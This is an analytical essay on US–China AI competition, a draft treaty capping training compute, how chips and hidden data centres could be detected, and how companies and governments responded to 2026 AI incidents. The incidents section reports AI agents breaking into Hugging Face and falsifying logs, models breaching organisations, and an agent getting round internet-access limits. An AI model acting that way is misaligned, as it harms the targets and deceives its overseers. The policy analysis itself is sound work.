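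A mistaken belief about a rival can still start a race. The United States began building the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would get one first. In late 1944, American investigators found that the German project was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Learning the truth about China's AI efforts would therefore help most before governments and companies have invested too much to stop.

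### Companies and states

Competition between companies is easier to control than competition between states, because companies have governments above them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that regulators, courts and customers punish unsafe drugs enough to keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety, even though being first to market is valuable. These pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a system is safe, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and no company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

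They name five factors that help companies cooperate. Each corresponds to something in the two-country game.

| Factor | What it changes in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each player's confidence that the other will hold back |
| Shared upside | Raises the 50 from mutual restraint |
| Low exposure | Raises the 10 for holding back alone |
| Low advantage | Lowers the 90 for racing alone |
| Shared downside | Makes a race between both players worse for each |

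Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research, more outside oversight, incentives to follow safety standards and correcting harmful misconceptions about AI. They also question whether being first is as valuable as companies think, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies will keep dealing with one another and can punish broken promises, though a sudden leap by one company would remove that check.

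Companies could also agree to slow down, although competition law limits what rivals may agree. A national regulator avoids that problem by binding every company in its country, so that none falls behind a domestic rival by obeying. Askell and her co-authors see the main weakness as the risk that companies might move abroad and countries might compete to attract them. A threat to move is less credible from companies that now depend on enormous data centres. Governments could also encourage projects to merge, which Armstrong and his co-authors think would usually lower the risk by reducing the number of teams.

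States have no regulator above them, so they have to rely on treaties, sanctions, deterrence and shared safety research. But the two kinds of competition reinforce each other, because companies cite China when they oppose regulation and governments cite it when they decline to impose any. OpenAI, for example, argued that copyright restrictions would damage America's chances against China. If the doubters are right about China, Washington could restrain its own companies and lose less than it fears. If they are wrong, domestic rules would still stop American companies from pressuring one another to move faster, but they would also shrink the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

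## Could an agreement to restrain AI be checked and enforced?

A country can safely hold back from a race only if it can tell whether its rivals are holding back too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has published a detailed plan for checking this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty that could keep such a halt in place for decades.

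### The draft treaty

The United States and China would join first. By the plan's estimates, an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause perhaps two years before somebody else did. The two would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI chips, and sanction those that refused to join. They would also form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed, and a technical body under it.

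The main limits apply to training, the process that gives an AI system its abilities. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that chips perform:

- Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.
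- Developers could give existing models up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling.

To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into monitored buildings. Inspectors would watch the chips with cameras and power meters, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also track every new chip from factory to data centre.

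A member that suspected a secret site could ask for an inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of itself, much as permanent members of the Security Council can block an investigation of germ weapons. A veto would at least alert the other side.

Members would not sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. If anyone seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then use cyber sabotage, seize chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

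Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Its numerical limits are guesses, because nobody knows how much computing makes an AI system dangerous, and they leave later negotiators to define exactly what counts as an AI chip. They cannot say how well the treaty would detect a secret government project, and they expect it to fail if someone finds a way to build powerful AI with far fewer chips.

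### Why the treaty counts chips

Anyone can copy an algorithm, but very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need. China has its own growing supply chain, but a government could not easily build one in secret.

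The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners, and Epoch's catalogue of large, visible data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the total.

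### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control the chips they know about. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and governments can halt production at the few factories that matter. Finding chips already hidden is harder. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what each size of site looks like with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast a site of that size could reach the treaty's ceiling.

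| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A huge site with the power supply of a small city |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Cooling towers that look out of place on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing unusual |

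A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power drawn by 10,000 H100 chips. It missed all four smaller sites. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a government could disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

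The treaty's limit is therefore far too low to enforce by satellite. A site just too small for satellites to spot could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 85 times the limit. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, electricity bills and informers. Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill ten sites of 10,000 chips each.

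Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the point where they expect AI to become dangerous, so one small breach might not be disastrous.

### A shrinking margin

Better algorithms would gradually use up that margin. Each year, researchers have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, something that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to a seventh.

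The draft treaty therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. This may be feasible while the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, but predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people, so fewer could reveal it.

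If research continued in secret, members would have to lower the ceiling to keep the same protection. The head of the technical body could lower it for 30 days, but after that either the United States or China could veto the change. Either country could therefore weaken the treaty by refusing to update it.

Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips contain as many chips as a 1,000-chip data centre, and none of them would stand out. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and bans research into this kind of training. Slow connections between sites currently make such training inefficient, but engineers may solve this problem.

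Developers cannot take back models they have already released for anyone to download. The draft would limit further training of these models, but someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

### Telling safe work from dangerous work

The same chip can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could let a data centre run existing models but fit it with cables too slow for training. But if a model can do AI research, running it becomes dangerous too. Scher and colleagues thought that the systems of August 2025 were not clearly capable of this, but that judgement will go out of date sooner than the rest of the plan.

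Inspectors could use several methods now, including visits, cameras and power measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 technical measures by how close they are to being usable. Most of the ready ones only monitor chips or support paperwork such as licences. The measures a treaty most needs are still in development:

- meters inside chips that record how much computing they do
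- mathematical proof that a developer trained a model as declared, without revealing trade secrets
- off-switches built into the hardware

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that a capable government could not secretly defeat. They think fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two years. On these estimates, remote monitoring is three to seven years away, if somebody pays for the work. Until then, either foreign inspectors would need continuous access to some of the most valuable buildings in each country, or the chips would have to be switched off.

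### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors already do much of what checking an AI agreement would require. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to check that civilian nuclear material does not go into bombs, while protecting commercial secrets. AI chips, like uranium, are physical goods with a traceable supply chain. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that checks on AI could become about as manageable as past nuclear checks if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in time.

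The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. A thief can copy a stolen AI model any number of times, unlike a stolen bomb. The number of chips needed for a given AI system keeps falling, whereas physics largely fixes the amount of plutonium a weapon needs. Private companies own most of the chips and use them for ordinary business. Governments accepted nuclear inspections after seeing Hiroshima, but they still disagree about the dangers of AI.

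The IAEA's record also shows that detection does not guarantee enforcement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Would cheating pay?

Inspections need not be perfect to deter a government that weighs its chances. In the racing game described earlier, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, each country gets 50 if both hold back. A country that races alone expects 61, and each expects 25 if both race. Suppose one country cheats, and the other catches it with probability d and starts racing too. The cheat then expects

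61(1 − d) + 25d = 61 − 36d,

which is less than 50 once d exceeds 31 per cent. If the government puts the risk of catastrophe at only 5 per cent, it has more to gain by cheating, and the required chance of detection rises to 67 per cent. No one has to fire a missile in this example, because the threat to resume racing is enough.

But detection deters cheating only if it comes before the cheat has succeeded. It may not deter leaders who are sure they won't be caught, or who think the danger is imaginary. And if a single hidden project could kill everyone, a 67 per cent chance of finding it is far too low.

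Military enforcement is the most dangerous part of the draft. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike on their data centres as an act of aggression. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons, as China, Russia and the United States do. A government under attack would probably not consider whether the strike was justified. The threat of a strike might work against a small country outside the treaty, but between the great powers it would add a risk of nuclear war. The treaty would therefore have to survive mainly because each great power preferred it to an AI race.

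Scher and colleagues reply that stating the threat openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out. This is plausible if everyone agrees on what counts as a violation, but less so if the evidence is ambiguous, such as an air-conditioned building whose purpose is unknown.

### How would the agreement end?

If AI became safe enough, countries would want the limits lifted, but they might disagree about when that had happened. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight earlier agreements, including nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None specified what its members had to achieve for the whole treaty to end. Most only provided a way for a dissatisfied country to leave, often by claiming that "extraordinary events" had endangered its interests. The United States used such a clause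 to leave a treaty on missile defences in 2002.

Negotiators could choose among several conditions for relaxing the limits, which Finke rates as follows.

| Condition | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI accidents or misuse | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
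| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium |

Ending the limits on a fixed date would be simple, but companies would spend the last years preparing to race. If lifting the limits depended on avoiding accidents, someone who wanted to keep them could stage one. Progress on safety is the most important condition, but experts disagree on how to measure it.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. Members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave with four months' notice. Four months is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members could respond before an outsider overtook them.

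Four months would give much less protection against a member that already had the chips. Scher and colleagues' terms, a year's notice and the surrender of the chips, would protect the others better, but few governments would give up that much in advance. When members disagree, Finke's plan favours a country that wants to race, since it could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Scher and colleagues' plan instead favours a country that wants to keep the limits, which could veto any change indefinitely.

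### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. The draft allows existing models to stay in use and exempts specialised systems for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, but general systems that might speed up all of science would have to wait, possibly for decades. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on the risk it removes. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies it, but someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject it.

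The treaty would also give two governments a veto over a technology that everyone uses, and the power to track researchers and approve their methods. Other countries could join the debate only by invitation. Hatz notes that critics have long objected to a similar division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The United States might also object because it would give up its lead, and China might suspect a plan to preserve American dominance, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan.

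Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, control of superintelligence could fall to one to ten people. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near and obeys its owners. If it is far off, the treaty would create new surveillance powers to prevent something that might not have happened for decades.

### Smaller agreements

Governments could start with measures that require less of them. Incident reporting, which nuclear power and aviation already use, would let one developer fix a fault before it caused another accident elsewhere. Hatz reviews a proposal for developers to decide in advance which events they must report, so that they have less room for excuses afterwards. Finke cites a public database with 370 AI incidents recorded for 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious people. But nobody outside a company can count the incidents it conceals, and companies that fear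 lawsuits have a reason to conceal them.

Shared testing could reduce disagreement about risk, which can start a race by itself. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China agree on how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The two countries could also warn each other before very large training runs, and exchange confidential descriptions of their most powerful systems without revealing how the systems work. A government that saw alarming results from its own model might become more cautious, whatever its rival did. But the tests would show nothing about a model that a government kept secret.

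Limits on particular uses of AI require the least trust when each side would want them anyway. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose a further promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Inspectors could hardly verify either promise, because both concern software that a government can change overnight. Victims would notice a cyberattack, though they might struggle to prove who was responsible.

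None of these measures would stop a country from building superintelligence, but they could help prepare a stricter agreement, particularly if the two countries also tested inspection methods at one data centre each. Such a trial would limit nobody's research, and it would show whether inspectors can identify forbidden training without learning the owner's secrets. Chip controls are still years from completion, so governments that wait for a crisis to start this work will have to negotiate without them.

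## Did the AI incidents of 2026 make companies and governments cooperate?

A treaty is easier to enforce if its members give up some sovereignty, for example by letting an outside body inspect or overrule them. But Barrett (2016) argues in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* that states have historically been unwilling to do this until after a catastrophe. With an existential threat, waiting that long would be fatal, because nobody could act on the lesson afterwards. In 2026, AI systems escaped their developers' control several times without causing a disaster. How companies and governments responded gives a first indication of whether a warning can be enough to make them cooperate.

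### Must a catastrophe come first?

Much of history fits Barrett's claim. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, and they accepted nuclear inspectors only after Hiroshima. Some milder cases don't fit. Members of the ozone treaty agreed that a large enough majority could tighten the limits for everyone. When governments set up the World Trade Organization in 1995, they accepted binding rulings on trade disputes without a recent disaster. In both cases, most governments expected to gain.

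An accident well short of a global catastrophe has also led to a binding treaty. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that obliges its members to report any nuclear accident likely to spread dangerous radiation across a border. The Soviet Union signed it, but the convention only required countries to share information and did not give foreigners a right to inspect Soviet reactors.

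A warning can also change what people believe without changing what they do. In the racing game described earlier, a government that doubled its estimate of the risk from 5 to 10 per cent after an accident would still race, because it would stop racing only if its estimate reached about 14 per cent.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, says they also falsified logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

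Other disclosures followed. At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data.

These incidents made it harder to argue that loss of control was only a theory. But people could still draw opposite conclusions from them, because anyone who already trusted the companies could point out that the companies had found the problem and stopped it. Like the vague warning in the Australian experiment, the incidents also did not show how much further developers could safely go.

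### What the companies did

Some companies paused AI training on their own. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent had got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to The Wall Street Journal.

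The pauses were real restraint and cost money, but each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. On 3 September, six days after lifting its hold, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk, though it restricted access to the model's hacking abilities. A company whose agents have attacked other businesses also has selfish reasons to pause, such as avoiding lawsuits. The August and September pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies would hold back when the danger fell mainly on other people.

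Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for slower AI development, a commitment that depends on rivals. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He proposed that independent safety evaluators work inside AI companies, that leading developers coordinate on safety, and that governments cooperate internationally. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, backed his call for caution.

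A company could carry out only the first proposal on its own. Anthropic committed to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace of development requires the other developers to take part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

Evaluators inside several companies could give each of them some assurance that the others were being careful. If Armstrong's model is right, the evaluators should report on precautions but not on how close the rivals are. However, a company can withdraw the pledge. In February 2026, five months before the breach, Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

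On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board. Competitors made the same promise at the same time, so none lost ground by making it. But the reported terms do not limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and no court can enforce it.

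Most of developers' binding duties predate the incidents. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters. The theory would predict this request from a company willing to be careful if its competitors had to be careful too, but large companies sometimes also favour rules that smaller ones would struggle to meet.

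### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials were discussing AI before any of these incidents. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks between their governments, but did not make clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, two months before the breach, and China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the discussion of AI at that meeting as light.

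After the breach, the two governments agreed at a summit in Washington in late September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said that the dialogue would next meet by November (official text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

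Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and to employ technical staff to handle the reports. He expects an AI agent breaking into computers in either country to be a likely trigger.

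The country receiving a warning also has to believe it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two could look identical to the victim, and a government that had ordered an attack would have reason to call it an accident. A government could support its claim of an accident by handing over the system's records, but those might reveal how the system works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information.

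Governments may also stop talking to each other when they are angry, which is when they most need to. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022 because a senior American politician had visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it since. On 2 and 3 November 2026, defence officials from both sides began new talks on crisis communication.

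Treasury secretary Scott Bessent is the American official most involved in the AI talks. In a speech on 10 November, he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could narrow disagreements about risk, but it would not oblige either country to delay a model that did badly in the tests.

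### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Later in the same interview he described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would require a person to take part whenever an armed drone chose a target, while the second would let the drone choose for itself once a person had launched the operation.

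Chinese accounts are vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. In the foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

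The claim that the leaders made a military agreement therefore rests mainly on Bessent's word. It is plausible because both governments had accepted human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, and this would extend the same idea. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Foreign inspectors would also find it very hard to check.

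Trump went further than Bessent on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. A leader can want both to win the race and to prevent accidents along the way, but one who believes that the winner takes everything will find it hard to accept a guardrail that slows his own side.

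### Chips and the call to slow down

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a Chinese company with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening limits on Chinese AI while he prepared to discuss cooperation.

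Unlike anything the two governments have agreed on, this rule is legally binding, but it restrains only one of the rivals. Its supporters can cite Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, and Bessent says the lead is also the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing sees the rule as using safety as an excuse to hold China back, and two Chinese ministries objected.

Amodei's essay had met the same suspicion. In it, he asked China to cooperate in slowing AI and Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Chinese spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and a state newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side if the United States also restricted China's access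 to computing power.

The United States and China could exchange warnings and test results while the chip controls remained, as Washington and Moscow exchanged warnings while they competed over missiles. A joint slowdown would be harder, because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it there. Xi has repeatedly called for international safety rules, and the head of China's security ministry wants a system for managing AI risks set up faster, but China has rejected slowing down on terms that preserve an American lead.

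### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year, but their reports may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states. Neither body can inspect a company, limit a training run or punish a government, and neither covers military uses of AI. A trusted panel could still help governments agree on how large the risk is, and the laboratory experiments suggest that such agreement is valuable.

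The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and the breach did not change the country's general position. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council in September. The Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

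### How much changed because of the incidents?

The table sorts the main steps by what they require. The last column is a rough judgement of whether each would have happened anyway.

| Step | What it amounts to | Legally binding? | Likely without the incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | Temporary restraint | No | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | Information | No | Less likely |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | No | Less likely |
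| US–China dialogue | Talk | No | Yes, agreed in May |
| US–China incident channel | Information | No published duty | Uncertain |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Promised restraint | No published text | Probably |
| American chip rule | Restraint imposed on a rival | Yes | Yes |
| UN panel and dialogue | Information and talk | No | Yes, created in 2025 |

The incidents had their clearest effect on the companies whose systems caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic connected their pauses to particular failures, and both resumed at least some of the work within weeks. The effect on governments is harder to separate from other causes. The incident channel is well suited to events like the July breach, but officials might have proposed one without the breach, since they had already agreed to talk and a hotline is a familiar idea. Trump turned towards joint guardrails after his party lost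 the midterm elections, in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. KJZZ also mentions a series of technology outages, after which he replaced his cyber director.

The events of 2026 so far support Barrett's claim, since no government has let a foreign body inspect its AI projects or overrule its decisions. Governments also look slow compared with how they responded to Chernobyl. Within five months of that accident, they adopted a binding duty to report nuclear accidents. Four months after the breach of Hugging Face, the United States and China were still working out how to report AI accidents voluntarily. But Chernobyl killed people and spread radiation over much of Europe. The incidents of 2026 were far milder, so they cannot show how governments would react to a warning as frightening as Chernobyl.

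### A first step or a substitute?

Optimists can reply that nuclear arms control also began modestly, with a hotline set up a few months after the Cuban crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to develop a habit of talking before an emergency happens. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Officials who have exchanged reports on small accidents will know whom to call about a large one, and may have learned whose reports to believe.

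The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about the agreements that come after a hotline. The test ban came within two months, but negotiators had been working on it since 1958, and the first limits on long-range missiles took another nine years. If Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is even roughly right, a similar delay would be far too long. Chip controls are also unfinished, which would slow negotiators even if their leaders wanted a treaty.

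Critics also worry that weak measures take the place of strong ones. A president who has signed an accord and opened a channel can tell voters that he has dealt with the problem, and companies can cite their auditors when a legislature proposes a law. This worry is more convincing about American law than about diplomacy with China. Congress could pass binding rules, and OpenAI has asked for them, but there is little sign that the two governments could have reached a stricter agreement. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, since China is near enough to the lead to think it can catch up.

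Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States was cutting back the summit's agenda. If the two leaders agree there on which incidents each must report and how quickly, the channel will become a commitment that others can hold them to. If they only announce that talks will continue, the channel will be unchanged since September.
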